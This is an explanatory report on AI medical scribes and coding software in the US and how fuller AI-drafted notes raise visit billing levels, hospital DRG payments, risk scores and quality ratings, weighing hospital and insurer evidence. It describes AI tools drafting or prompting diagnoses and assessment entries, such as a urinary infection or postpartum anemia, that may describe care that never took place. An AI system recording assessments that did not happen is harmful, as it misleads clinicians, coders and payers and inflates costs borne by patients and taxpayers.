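# AI scribes and the unrequested rise in billing levels, risk scores and quality ratings

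## How a visit note becomes a bill, a risk score and a quality rating

An AI scribe is software that records a medical visit, transcribes the conversation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician then corrects and signs. It is also called an ambient scribe because it runs in the background during the visit. Its original appeal was that it reduced typing. American clinicians work an average of 57 hours a week, including seven on administration, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The briefing cites an American Medical Association survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for notes or billing codes rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2026.

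In the United States, the next doctor reads a clinical note to find out what happened, and billing staff use it to work out what to charge for the visit. The diagnoses in it also go into formulas that predict how much a patient will cost to insure, and into others that predict how many of a hospital's patients will die. So a tool that changes what doctors write can change what they earn, how sick their patients look and how good their hospital looks, even if the care stays the same.

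### From conversation to claim

The clinician starts the recording at the beginning of the visit, on a phone or inside the electronic health record. Speech recognition turns the audio into a transcript, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft note. According to *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, by the health-data company Trilliant Health, the software picks out the clinically relevant parts of the conversation, extracts symptoms, diagnoses and medications, and arranges them in the patient's record. A typical note has a history (what the patient reported), an examination (what the doctor found) and an "assessment and plan", which lists the patient's problems with what the doctor thinks of each one and plans to do about it. The software can put a passing remark in the history or the plan, or leave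 it out.

Older tools left the doctor to decide what went into the note. With dictation, the doctor speaks the note after the visit and the software types it, so the note contains only what the doctor thought worth saying. An AI scribe gives the doctor a full draft to edit, so leaving out a minor matter now means deleting it rather than just not mentioning it.

After the doctor signs the note, medical coders read it along with other paperwork from the visit and assign standard codes for the patient's diagnoses and the services the doctor provided. Software that suggests codes is already widely used, and GAO reports that newer products may assign them on their own. Some AI scribes also suggest billing codes. The practice then sends the codes to the insurer as a claim, which is the bill.

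Coders and insurers are not present at the visit, so they depend on the note. Some scribes do not store the recording or the transcript, and GAO points out that this limits how far a hospital or practice can check the tool's accuracy for itself. When the audio is gone, the signed note is close to the only evidence of what was said, and a mistake the doctor missed is very hard for anyone else to find.

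### How an office visit gets its level

A practice's payment for an office visit depends on the visit's level, which runs from 1 to 5. The levels come from the evaluation and management (E/M) codes in CPT, the American Medical Association's catalogue of medical services. An established patient is one whom the same doctor, or a colleague of the same specialty in the practice, has seen within the past three years. The codes for these patients run from 99211 to 99215, and the last digit is the level.

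Since 2021 doctors have had two ways to choose it: by total time or by medical decision-making.

Total time covers everything the doctor personally does for the patient on the day of the visit, face to face or not, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Coding for evaluation and management services*. Staff time does not count. A price list from the American Urological Association (AUA) gives 20 to 29 minutes for 99213 and 30 to 39 for 99214. Writing the note counts toward the total, so a scribe that saves typing should, if anything, lower a time-based level slightly; GAO mentions one study in which the saving was two minutes per appointment. Recording the visit has a small effect in the other direction because it gives the exact length of the conversation, and Trilliant Health thinks it is almost certainly more accurate on this than past practice. But a longer note does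 not make the visit longer, so extra text can raise the level only through medical decision-making.

The four grades of medical decision-making are straightforward, low, moderate and high, which correspond to levels 2 to 5. *CPT® Evaluation and Management (E/M) Code and Guideline Changes* (American Medical Association, 2022) bases the grade on three elements: the number and complexity of the problems the doctor addresses, the amount and complexity of the data the doctor reviews and analyzes, and the risk of complications from how the doctor manages the patient. A visit qualifies for a grade when at least two of the three elements meet or exceed it.

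The table shows the main ways to reach each grade, along with AUA's time bands and the 2026 Medicare prices for a visit in a doctor's own office. A data "item" means ordering a test, reading a test result or reading notes from an outside source.

| Code | Grade | Problems (any one line is enough) | Data | Risk | Total time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99212 | Straightforward | 1 minor problem | Minimal or none | Minimal | 10–19 min | $59.45 |
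| 99213 | Low | 1 stable chronic illness<br>2 or more minor problems<br>1 uncomplicated acute illness | 2 items, or a history from someone other than the patient when the patient cannot give a reliable one | Low | 20–29 min | $95.19 |
| 99214 | Moderate | 2 or more stable chronic illnesses<br>1 chronic illness that is getting worse or poorly controlled<br>1 new problem with an uncertain outlook | 3 items, or the doctor's own reading of a test, or a discussion with an outside clinician | Moderate, for example prescription drug management | 30–39 min | $135.61 |
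| 99215 | High | 1 chronic illness with a severe flare-up<br>1 illness or injury that threatens life or bodily function | At least two of the three routes listed for 99214 | High, for example a decision about hospitalization | 40–54 min | $192.39 |

The table omits history and examination, whose extent has not affected the level of an office visit since 2021. Doctors may still need them for clinical reasons, malpractice protection and quality measurement, as AAFP notes, but a scribe could add a page of family history without changing the bill. The rules are still in force. The same definitions and grading table appear in the Industrial Commission of Arizona's *Evaluation and Management Guidelines* (2026), part of that state's fee schedule for 2026 and 2027.

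So extra words matter only when they concern problems, data or risk, but quite ordinary sentences do. When a patient with back pain asks for a scan and the doctor explains why it would not help, that conversation can count as a test order under the American Medical Association's rules, provided the note records it. Treatments that doctor and patient discuss and reject can likewise count toward risk. A patient's trouble with food or housing counts toward moderate risk if it significantly limits diagnosis or treatment. The rules define "stable" by the patient's own treatment goal, so someone whose blood pressure has been above target for years is not stable, even with no symptoms and no change. One poorly controlled chronic illness can count as much as two stable ones.

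A recording captures all of this, which a doctor typing from memory at the end of the day could easily leave out. The 2021 rules no longer give credit for the length of the note, but they give credit for what the doctor and patient discussed, and a scribe has a transcript of that discussion.

### What it means to "address" a problem

Only problems that the doctor addressed count toward the billing level. The American Medical Association treats a problem as addressed, or managed, when it is "evaluated or treated at the encounter" by the clinician who reports the service. Considering a further test or treatment is enough, even if the patient declines it or the risks outweigh the benefits.

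The definition also has exclusions. A problem does not count if the note says only that another professional is managing it, without documenting additional assessment or coordination of care. A referral does not count if the doctor neither evaluated the problem nor considered treating it. A background illness counts only if the doctor addressed it and its presence added to the data or to the risk. Millette (2022), a family physician who writes about coding, simplifies the rule in *E/M office visit coding series* to counting only the problems the doctor evaluates at that visit.

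All of this concerns what the doctor did, but the coder has only the note the doctor signed. The American Medical Association adds that its guidelines for choosing a code do not set documentation requirements, and that the main purpose of documentation is to support the patient's care. A note could always differ from what the doctor did, but when doctors wrote their own notes, this happened mostly because they chose to write it that way or were tired.

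### One visit, two notes

Suppose a patient takes medication for high blood pressure, is at her target, and comes in to renew the prescription. While the doctor enters the renewal, the patient mentions that her diabetes is fine too and that her sugar readings at home have been normal. The doctor says, "Good, keep taking the metformin," and orders no tests. The visit and its paperwork take the doctor 15 minutes. That would be a level 2 visit if coded by time, so the doctor codes it by medical decision-making instead.

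Suppose first that the doctor types the note. The assessment and plan has one entry: hypertension, at goal, renew lisinopril. Diabetes appears only in the list of past conditions. The coder goes through the elements:

1. Problems: one stable chronic illness, which is low.
2. Data: no tests and no outside notes, which is minimal.
3. Risk: the doctor managed a prescription drug, which is moderate.

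Moderate medical decision-making requires at least two elements to be rated moderate or higher, and only risk is. Low requires at least two to be rated low or higher, and both problems and risk are, so the visit is coded as 99213.

Now suppose that a scribe drafts the note from the recording. The hypertension entry is the same, but a second one follows it: type 2 diabetes, stable, home glucose readings at goal, continue metformin, review at next visit. The coder repeats the exercise:

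1. Problems: two stable chronic illnesses, which is moderate.
2. Data: still minimal.
3. Risk: still moderate.

Two elements now reach moderate, so the visit is a 99214. Data did not affect either result. Millette's general shortcut is that when a doctor handles a level 3 or level 4 problem and manages any prescription medication, the level of the visit matches the level of the problems. He says this works for a significant percentage of visits. In any of those visits, one more entry in the plan can change the price.

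The prices come from relative value units, or RVUs. Medicare assigns each service RVUs for the physician's work, the expenses of running a practice and malpractice insurance, then multiplies their sum by a dollar amount called the conversion factor, as CodingIntel's *2026 conversion factor* explains. For most clinicians in 2026 that factor is $33.40, according to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Comparison 2025 vs 2026 Office Based Medicare Payments* (2025) lists totals of 2.85 RVUs for 99213 and 4.06 for 99214. That makes $95.19 for the short note and $135.61 for the longer one, a difference of $40.42, or 42 percent. These are national averages before regional adjustment. When the visit takes place in a hospital facility, the physician's fee is lower because it covers less of the overhead, and the difference falls to $27.05.

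At Medicare's office prices, about $40 a visit on two visits a day comes to about $17,800 a year for one doctor working 220 days. RVUs can also directly affect doctors' pay, since many employers base it on the work portion.

The payment gap between a 99213 and a 99214 will change on January 1, 2027. The conversion factor drops to $32.63 that day, mostly because a one-year increase from Congress expires, as Littrell (2026) reports in *Medicare's final 2027 fee schedule cuts pay*. KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026) gives the same cause. If the RVUs of the two codes stayed the same, the gap would fall to about $39.48. Another change in the same rule would widen the gap for some visits. Doctors can now use a code called G2211 to add a flat $17.37 to certain visits for complexity, whether the visit is a 99213 or a 99214. From January the add-on becomes a modifier that raises the price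 of the visit by 16 percent, so a higher-level visit gets a bigger add-on. With unchanged RVUs, the gap would then be about $45.80 for visits that carry the modifier. Clinicians in certain Medicare programs that hold groups of providers accountable for their patients' costs can use a 32 percent version, which would bring the gap to about $52.

Which of the two notes is right depends on whether the doctor actually assessed the diabetes. If the doctor considered the glucose readings, judged that the treatment was working and decided to leave it alone, that was an evaluation, and on this view the short note left unbilled $40.42 that the practice had earned. If the doctor was looking at the screen and said "good" out of habit, the diabetes entry describes an assessment that never took place, and Medicare pays $40.42 for it. A strict auditor might also question whether the diabetes added anything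 to the data or the risk of this visit. The recording could be identical in either case. Only the doctor knows which it was, and the chance to say so comes during review, when a finished and plausible draft is already on the screen.

### Where the diagnoses go next

The second entry raises the billing level and also puts diabetes on the claim as a diagnosis the doctor dealt with. Recorded diagnoses are used for more than setting the billing level.

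Medicare pays hospitals a fixed amount for each stay, based on the stay's diagnosis-related group (DRG). If the hospital records a secondary diagnosis, which is a condition other than the main reason for the stay, the stay can move into a group for which Medicare pays more.

In Medicare Advantage, private insurers run the coverage and the government pays each plan a sum per member. The government adjusts that sum by a risk score, a prediction of the member's costs based on age, sex and recorded diagnoses. Certain groups of diagnoses, called hierarchical condition categories (HCCs), each add a fixed amount to the score. Diabetes, for example, belongs to one of these groups.

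Quality ratings often compare a hospital's actual deaths or complications with the number a formula predicts from its patients' recorded diagnoses. Longer lists of diagnoses raise the prediction, so the same number of deaths looks better.

*Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) shows that who gets the extra money depends on the payment arrangement. When an insurer pays for each visit, a higher billing level brings more revenue straight to the clinician or the health system. In Medicare Advantage, the plan collects the gain from a higher risk score, and doctors get a share only if their contract with the plan gives them one. The extra money comes from taxpayers through Medicare Advantage, or from employers and workers through their premiums. GAO calls the overall effect of AI scribes on health spending uncertain.

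Nobody in the example set out to raise the bill. The doctor wanted to stop typing, the patient wanted her pills, and the software was asked only to write down the visit. The price still rose by 42 percent, and the claim included a diagnosis that the doctor's own note would have left in a list of past conditions. The rest of this report is about what happens when such a tool changes bills, risk scores and quality ratings across millions of visits.

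## The case that AI scribes record work that used to go unrecorded

Many hospitals, clinicians and scribe makers would say that the shorter of the two notes for the patient with high blood pressure and diabetes is the wrong one. In their view, the doctor did assess the diabetes and left it out of the plan only because typing it up was a chore. If thousands of doctors routinely did the same, insurers have been underpaying for years, and a scribe that raises the bill is only correcting it.

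### What hospitals and clinicians argue

Bobby DuPre, a rheumatologist and the chief medical information officer for FMOL Health's clinics in Louisiana, argues in Trang (2026), *Everyone agrees AI scribes are increasing health care costs*, that burnt-out clinicians often write only what they need to bill for a visit, usually at level 3. Once FMOL's clinicians had a scribe called Suki, the fuller notes showed that some of these visits had been complex or long enough for level 4 or 5. FMOL's level 4 visits rose by 6.5 percent.

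DuPre attributes only part of the increase in billing to better notes. Suki also suggests codes. In his example, a doctor and patient discussed a urinary tract infection that is missing from the visit's diagnoses, and a prompt flags the omission and offers to add the infection with an assessment and plan. Clinicians who type less also have time to see more patients, which brings in more money without changing the level of any visit.

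Others share his reading. Trilliant Health, whose analysts found higher visit levels at health systems that adopted scribes, thinks better documentation under the rules is a likelier cause than fraud, according to the conference organizer HLTH (2026). Ambience, a scribe maker, goes further. In a release reported by NBC Miami, it says its software beats "physician benchmarks" by 27 percent at picking codes from ICD-10, the standard list of about 70,000 diagnoses. The health system Providence has a different explanation for its rise in RVUs, which came with no change in appointments per day. In Healthcare Innovation's *Providence Continues to Measure Impact of Ambient AI on Its Clinicians*, a Providence spokesperson suggests that clinicians can now handle complex patients more efficiently and so provide more services. If so, the extra money pays for extra care and has little to do with work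 that used to go unrecorded.

The American Hospital Association, the main lobby group for hospitals, is less willing to concede that scribes raise billing. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), it calls the claim that AI tools have increased coding intensity "unsubstantiated" and attributes the increase to an aging population, more chronic disease, the move of simpler care out of hospitals and changes in the coding guidelines. It says clinicians decide the level of care and have legal, ethical and contractual duties to code properly. It also accuses insurers of wanting "it both ways" by treating their members as sick when the payments they receive depend on it, but as healthier when a doctor bills them.

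The association's main figures are a 5 percent rise in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024, and an estimate that sicker patients account for 19 percent of the growth in hospital expenses over the same years. Scribes weren't common for much of that period, so something else was already pushing up recorded severity. But the case-mix index averages the payment weights of a hospital's DRGs, which depend partly on which secondary diagnoses the hospital records, so a higher index can mean sicker patients or just more recorded diagnoses. The index also covers hospital stays, while DuPre is talking about office visits. And an aging population can't easily explain a jump in the months after a clinic starts using a scribe.

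The association's defense is also hard to combine with DuPre's, because if scribes have not raised billing, they have not uncovered much unbilled work either. Caroline Pearson, who runs the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a nonprofit that evaluates health technology, told Trang that investors, insurers and providers at a private meeting all accepted that scribes increase coding intensity. If they are right, hospitals need to argue, as DuPre does, that the rise is real and deserved.

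### How often doctors undercoded before AI

That argument holds only if doctors were undercoding, meaning billing a lower level than their work supported. In 2006, family physicians billed 55.2 percent of established patients' visits at level 3, according to the Medicare data in MDedge's *10 billing & coding tips to boost your reimbursement*. Doctors may have picked the middle code out of habit, or most visits may really have been level 3, and someone would have to code the visits again to find out.

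For *Accuracy of CPT Evaluation and Management Coding by Family Physicians*, King, Sharp and Lipsky (2001) mailed six invented visit notes to family physicians in Illinois. The 205 who replied chose a code for each note, and the researchers compared those codes with the majority view of five expert coders. For *Improper Payments for Evaluation and Management Services Cost Medicare Billions in 2010*, the inspector general of the federal health department (HHS OIG) had professional coders check a sample of Medicare claims from real visits against the medical records. Clark (2014) reports how many were coded too high and too low. *Impact of Coding Curriculum on Dermatology Resident Billing*, a smaller and more recent study, covers doctors in training. The figures below are from before they took a coding course.

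| Source | Visits | Billed too low | Billed too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and colleagues | Invented notes, established patients, 1999–2000 | 33% | 16% |
| King and colleagues | Invented notes, new patients, 1999–2000 | 1% | 82% |
| HHS OIG, split from Clark | Medicare visits, 2010 | 14.5% | 26% |
| *Impact of Coding Curriculum on Dermatology Resident Billing* | Dermatology residents' visits | 35% | 8% |

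Undercoding was clearly common. *The Fermi problem*, a paper on billing losses in Florida, cites a 2010 study by Holt and colleagues in which a third of family medicine visits were undercoded. But overcoding was common too, and in the Medicare sample it was the more frequent error. The 82 percent figure for new patients is probably too pessimistic, because King and colleagues picked simple cases, which leave more room to err upward than downward. The Illinois and Medicare figures also predate the 2021 rules, so they are a poor guide to today's error rates.

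A bigger problem with using these numbers to defend scribes is that the Illinois and Medicare reviewers compared the doctor's code with a note, while DuPre's complaint is that the note recorded less than what happened in the visit. The Illinois doctors all worked from the same finished notes and still chose too low a code for a third of the established patients. Longer notes would not have prevented that, though software that suggests codes might have.

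Testing DuPre's claim requires an observer at the visit. King and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Chao and colleagues in which trained observers coded visits. The doctors' codes for established patients matched the observers' codes 55 percent of the time. The errors were split about equally between codes that were too high and too low, so billing exactly what the observers saw would have lowered about as many bills as it raised.

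So a scribe that only made bills accurate should move some visits down a level. A fuller note would probably do that rarely, since extra text mostly gives a coder more reasons to bill higher. If a doctor was already billing 99214 from a thin note, a fuller one doesn't change the price but makes the bill easier to defend.

### The Wisconsin trial

The best evidence that AI-written notes support the bills based on them comes from a randomized trial at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. Afshar and Baumann's *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* describes how 66 doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners got Abridge, a commercial scribe, over 24 weeks. They started in three groups of 21 to 23, six weeks apart and in random order, and those still waiting served as the comparison. The hospital and the National Institutes of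 Health paid for the study, and Abridge contributed no funding. The trial mainly studied well-being, and the scribe lowered exhaustion and disengagement by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

Professional coders reviewed a sample of 6,110 notes, half of them written with the AI scribe Abridge. They scored from 0 to 10 how well the documentation matched the diagnoses on the final bill. The Abridge notes averaged 6.87 and the others 5.94, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001).

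Those two averages come from the slides of a talk by Afshar and Baumann. Consultant360 reports that the version published in *NEJM AI* found a difference in the same direction and at the same level of significance. The sources describe the result differently, though. The slides refer to "alignment" between the documentation and the billing diagnosis, Consultant360 refers to better "accuracy" of the billing codes, and UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* refers to better "accuracy of the notes for diagnosis billing".

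"Alignment" is the better word, because the coders were comparing the bill with the note. A high score means that the two match, but the note could still misdescribe the visit or include a diagnosis that nobody needed to record.

A template change before the trial shows how easily such a measure can move. UW Health's old note template automatically copied in the diagnoses the clinician had entered for the visit. When the health system introduced Abridge, it dropped that list to simplify the note. The match between notes and diagnosis codes fell from 79 percent to 35 percent, as Afshar, Resnik and colleagues (2025) report in *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*. UW Health then restored the list and gave clinicians more training, and the match returned to 80 percent. The patients presumably changed little in that time, so most of the drop and recovery probably came from removing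 and restoring the automatically copied list. A difference between templates could affect a comparison of AI and human notes in the same way.

The mismatches Afshar and colleagues found also affect payment in different ways. Some diagnoses were in the note but missing from the visit's diagnosis list, so adding them could bring in more money. Others were on the list but had no support in the note. A practice can fix an unsupported diagnosis by deleting it or by adding a sentence to the note that supports it. Either would improve the match, but only deletion would take the diagnosis off the bill.

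The coding comparison doesn't have the benefit of randomization either, because Afshar and Baumann sorted the notes by whether the practitioner had used Abridge, not by whether the practitioner had been randomly assigned access to it at the time. Practitioners typically used it for about 71 percent of their notes, and the visits they chose to record may have been easier to code. The scores also cover only diagnoses, so they can't show whether a visit billed as 99214 should have been billed as 99213.

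*Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers* (Xi, 2026) reports that the trial's researchers also compared 7,966 AI-written notes with transcripts of the visits. The notes averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness, which makes wholesale invention unlikely. But notes typed from memory have no transcripts for comparison, so these scores can't show whether the AI notes were more faithful than the ones they replaced. A transcript also can't show whether the doctor who said "good" had thought about the diabetes.

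### When a fuller note is a more accurate one

A fuller note is more accurate if the extra items are true, the doctor addressed them during the visit, and they are relevant to the patient's care. Otherwise, they may make the note worse.

In DuPre's example of a urinary tract infection, whether the prompt is right depends on what happened during the visit. Suppose the patient describes burning, and the doctor orders a urine test, prescribes an antibiotic and forgets to list the infection. The prompt then catches a mistake. The practice should bill for that work, and the next doctor should know about it. But the patient might instead mention an infection that an urgent care clinic treated last spring. She did have one, but today's doctor did nothing about it. Or she might wonder aloud whether she has one now, and the doctor explains why that is unlikely. Listing an infection would then be false,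 because the doctor assessed her concern but didn't diagnose an infection.

In each case the doctor and patient "talked about" a urinary tract infection, so a prompt triggered by the topic alone could appear every time. The offer to draft the assessment and plan makes this more serious, because coders look there for proof that the doctor dealt with the problem, and one click could supply both the diagnosis and the evidence for it.

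Relevance is harder to judge. A doctor treating a man's sprained ankle may tell him to keep taking his reflux medicine, and reasonable doctors could disagree about whether that advice belongs in the note.

The American Hospital Association would answer that the clinician remains responsible for the coding, whatever the software drafts. That responsibility deters doctors from inventing a diagnosis, but it is a much weaker deterrent to accepting a plausible sentence that is already on the screen when they only half remember the conversation.

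DuPre's case is strongest for problems that the doctor would have written down with ten more minutes. One way to find them would be to ask doctors after a visit, before they see the scribe's draft, which problems they dealt with. Entries that appear only in the draft would then need another justification. The Wisconsin coders could not tell these two groups apart, because they had the notes and bills but not the doctors' own accounts.

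### Whether fuller notes improve later care

A fuller note could be useful even if it brought in no extra money. A doctor who sees the diabetic patient next year would learn from the long note that her home readings were at goal on metformin, and could compare later readings with them if they got worse. DuPre also thinks the scribe has improved his visits. He told Trang that he now sums up each visit aloud, for the patient as well as the recording, and that this helps patients raise things they had not yet discussed. One woman he had treated for 15 years told him he had never been so engaged. If many doctors start doing this, some notes will be longer because more happened in the visit, and that justifies a higher bill better than a fuller account of the same visit does.

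The evidence on later care is thin. Researchers at UW Health invited 856 patients of clinicians in the trial to an interview, and 20 took part. Afshar and Baumann report that these patients found the notes more readable, thorough and actionable, and better understood their care plans and next steps between visits. That is encouraging, but people who volunteer to discuss their doctor's new software may like it more than most. Their impressions also don't show whether they had fewer missed tests or hospital stays. DuPre suggests that clinicians who see more patients might keep some of them out of the emergency room and so lower costs in the long run, but the health economists Trang interviewed were skeptical.

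## The case that fuller notes raise payment without more care

Insurers and many health economists judge the extra payment by whether it buys more care. The patient with high blood pressure and diabetes goes home with the same prescriptions whichever note her doctor signs, but the longer note costs Medicare $40.42 more. On this view, it hardly matters whether the diabetes entry is true. Insurers pay more for complex patients because they usually take more work, so if the work stays the same, the extra payment buys no additional care.

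A hospital could defend every diagnosis on its bills and still be paid more without providing more care. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, thinks many of the diagnoses that AI helps hospitals record are legitimate, but that some "clinically just don't really matter", according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). Mehmet Oz, who runs Medicare as the administrator of CMS, expects AI to "turbocharge" billing and raise costs in the short term, but thinks the long-term savings will be worth it, according to Hughes's *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says* (2026).

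### Nong and Neprash's argument

Paige Nong and Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota apply this reasoning to scribes in *Unintended Consequences of Using Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes for Billing* (JAMA Health Forum, January 2026). Neprash explains it in *Exclusive Interview with the Researcher*, on the website of NIHCM, the foundation that funded the work.

She says scribes could save money if they reduce burnout and fewer clinicians quit. But she thinks they may raise spending because so many come with billing tools. Many vendors promise that more complete notes will lead to higher-intensity billing. Some advertise that their scribes will maximize the number and severity of recorded diagnoses, which raises payments that depend on risk scores.

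A scribe costs $300 to $500 per user per month, and Neprash expects some organizations to press clinicians to see more patients to cover that. Billing visits at higher levels would also cover it. At Medicare's office prices, a practice would need to bill about 90 to 150 visits per user each year as 99214 instead of 99213, or two or three a week. Actual gains may be smaller. Healthcare Brew cites a UCSF Health study that found a gain of $3,044 a year per physician, less than the cheapest of these subscriptions.

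Neprash also worries about preventive visits. Most American health plans cover a yearly checkup at no charge to the patient. If the patient mentions a sore knee and the doctor looks into it, the practice may be able to bill for a problem visit too, and the patient may owe part of that bill. A doctor who spent a minute on the knee might not have bothered to bill for it. With a scribe, the draft note may already include a separate entry and plan for the knee, and the patient may learn of the extra charge only when the bill arrives. Neprash thinks such surprises could erode patients' trust in their clinicians.

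All of this is prediction. Neprash says policymakers still need good evidence on whether any extra spending represents valuable care, upcoding "or something in between". The insurers have tried to supply that evidence, mostly for hospital stays, where more money is at stake than in office visits.

### How a blood test becomes a paid diagnosis

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of health insurers across the country, attributes most of the extra hospital spending in its latest analysis to secondary diagnoses. It says these diagnoses may come from "single laboratory values", which makes them easy for AI to find. Its main example is anemia after blood loss.

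Suppose a woman loses a little more blood than usual while giving birth, but feels well afterward:

1. The next morning, the laboratory measures her hemoglobin, the protein in blood that carries oxygen, and the result is somewhat low.
2. Software that scans hospital records finds the result and suggests acute posthemorrhagic anemia, which has the code D62.
3. A doctor agrees and writes the diagnosis in the record. Coding rules don't let a coder infer a diagnosis from a laboratory result alone, so the software needs the doctor for this step.
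4. The coder adds D62 to the claim. Medicare classes D62 as a complication or comorbidity (CC), so the stay moves from DRG 807, a vaginal delivery without such a condition, to DRG 806, the same delivery with one. An insurer that pays by these groups now owes more.

Cheryl Ericson, a nurse who specializes in hospital documentation, writes in RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* that only about a quarter of the more than 73,000 diagnosis codes are CCs or major CCs, the more serious grade. She rightly objects to the association's statement that each secondary diagnosis lets a hospital bill more. Most don't change the payment, and a second CC usually adds nothing to the first. But this also means that software can raise the payment for a whole stay by finding one missing code.

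Ericson explains that a condition qualifies as a CC if it would lengthen the stay by at least a day in at least 75 percent of patients. The higher price is based on that expected burden, but the hospital collects it even if the woman in the example goes home on schedule.

### Anemia and transfusions in the March 2026 analysis

In March 2026 Blue Health Intelligence, the association's data analytics partner, tested whether treatment had kept up with diagnoses. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analyzed commercially insured patients' hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025. The participating Blue Cross plans have about 62 million members.

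The analysis covered only types of stay with more than one severity grade, and counted a stay as complex if its DRG indicated a complication or comorbidity (CC) or a major CC. In the 10 percent of hospitals with the fastest growth, the share of complex stays rose from 46.8 to 59.8 percent. In the rest, it rose from 51.2 to 55.4 percent. Sorting hospitals by growth guarantees that one group grew faster, so the difference between the groups doesn't prove much.

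The more useful test compares diagnoses with treatment. Wennberg and colleagues use the term "discordant care" for cases where patients look sicker in their records but their treatment does not change to match. For maternity stays, they counted how often hospitals recorded D62, the code for anemia from acute blood loss, and how often patients received a blood transfusion, which is easy to identify in claims.

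| Maternity stays | Anemia, spring 2022 | Anemia, early 2025 | Transfusion, spring 2022 | Transfusion, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals where anemia coding grew by 30% or more | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The hospitals in the first group gave about one extra transfusion for every 20 extra anemia diagnoses. If serious bleeding had become three times as common there, transfusions should have roughly tripled too.

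The first group also started with about half as many anemia diagnoses as the others, but only about a quarter fewer transfusions. So it may have been missing real cases, as hospitals would argue. Catching up with the other hospitals would explain nearly half of the increase, but not why the first group then went well past them, unless the other hospitals were missing many cases too.

One Blue Cross plan audited maternity cases at a hospital system with some of the fastest growth in the country. The share of its maternity stays coded D62 had risen from 2.9 percent in 2022 to 23.5 percent in 2024. Fewer than 20 percent of the audited cases met clinical criteria for postpartum anemia. This is the insurers' best evidence that some of the diagnoses were wrong rather than just unimportant. But the plan picked an extreme hospital system and used its own obstetrician. Wennberg and colleagues also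 don't give the number of cases or the criteria.

The plan also stood to gain from the result, since an insurer can refuse to pay for a diagnosis it finds unsupported. The American Hospital Association notes that insurers have a poor record too, citing a federal advisory commission's finding that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to private Medicare plans. HHS OIG sampled 271 cases in which Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Alabama had submitted diagnoses at high risk of error to Medicare, and found that the medical records did not support the diagnosis in 247 of them. The plan's financial stake and insurers' record are good reasons to want someone independent to repeat the maternity audit, but weaker reasons to doubt the transfusion figures, which come from the hospitals' own claims.

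### Whether transfusions are the right test

Ericson mainly objects that a patient can have anemia without needing a transfusion. The official rules let a hospital report a secondary diagnosis if the condition required clinical evaluation, treatment, diagnostic procedures, a longer stay, or more nursing care or monitoring. Doctors first treat heavy bleeding after birth with fluids and with drugs that make the uterus contract, and Ericson thinks the use of those drugs can make the diagnosis reportable. A test that counts only transfusions misses this other care, as well as iron tablets.

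She is right that the absence of a transfusion proves little about any one patient. Even in the hospitals where anemia coding barely changed, about 8 percent of maternity patients had the diagnosis and about 1 percent received blood. The trend over time is better evidence, but it has a similar limit. If a hospital started recording mild anemia that it used to ignore, diagnoses would rise but transfusions would not. So the test suggests that most of the newly diagnosed patients were not severely anemic, but it can't show that they had no anemia at all.

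Ericson also suggests that hospitals may be recognizing more hemorrhages since the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, created safety measures for hemorrhage. That may explain some of the growth, but the measures were not aimed at the small group of hospitals where the growth was concentrated.

Still, the insurers' economic argument holds despite her objection. A doctor can evaluate a mild anemia, decide to do nothing and record it correctly, and the insurer then pays the higher price for a patient who needed hardly any extra care. Ericson's own practice is stricter than the rules she cites. She would not ask a doctor to consider adding the diagnosis if the only evidence came from routine blood counts, which is what the software in the example above did. She also accepts that some hospitals may report it too often.

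### How the insurers linked the rise to AI

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association had no list showing which hospitals used which AI tools, so its *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* began with hospitals that had publicly disclosed their use of AI, or whose vendor had. One facility's complexity rating rose by 6.7 percent after it announced its switch to AI, compared with 0.9 percent at other facilities in the same state. The comparison is sensible, but it covers only one facility.

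The analysts then looked at all facilities nationwide and found that some "followed the same patterns" as the known AI users. This step is close to circular, because analysts who treat a jump in coding as a sign of AI will find that AI goes with jumps in coding. Luke Chalker of Blue Health Intelligence defends the inference in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement*. He says that neither the place of care nor public health could explain the sudden jump at some facilities, that care had not changed much, and that hospitals were adopting the technology at the same time.

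The timing fits less well than he suggests. Wennberg and colleagues treat 2022 and 2023 as a baseline before significant AI adoption. But in their fastest-growing hospitals, the share of complex stays had already reached 54.2 percent by the last quarter of 2023, and more than half of the total rise had occurred by then. Some of these hospitals may have adopted AI early. Others probably relied on human coders to search charts for the same diagnoses, as hospitals did before AI. Wennberg and colleagues cite earlier research that found similar increases between 2012 and 2019.

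Another difficulty is that "AI" here covers both scribes and coding software, which searches the whole record, including laboratory results, for diagnoses to bill. Wennberg and colleagues describe both tools but don't estimate their effects separately. In a survey they mention of 43 nonprofit health systems from the fall of 2024, 60 percent were testing or using scribes and 45 percent were testing or using software that codes on its own. Many hospitals probably had both.

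The anemia example could happen without a scribe, because the blood test is in the record whether or not anyone discusses it. But if a doctor on morning rounds tells the patient that her blood count has "dipped a bit", a scribe's draft note might list acute blood loss anemia with a plan to monitor it. Once the doctor signs the note, the coder has the diagnosis in a clinician's note. The association has not measured how often this happens, so its analyses are much better evidence about coding software than about scribes. Wennberg and colleagues say that the effect of scribes on affordability needs further study.

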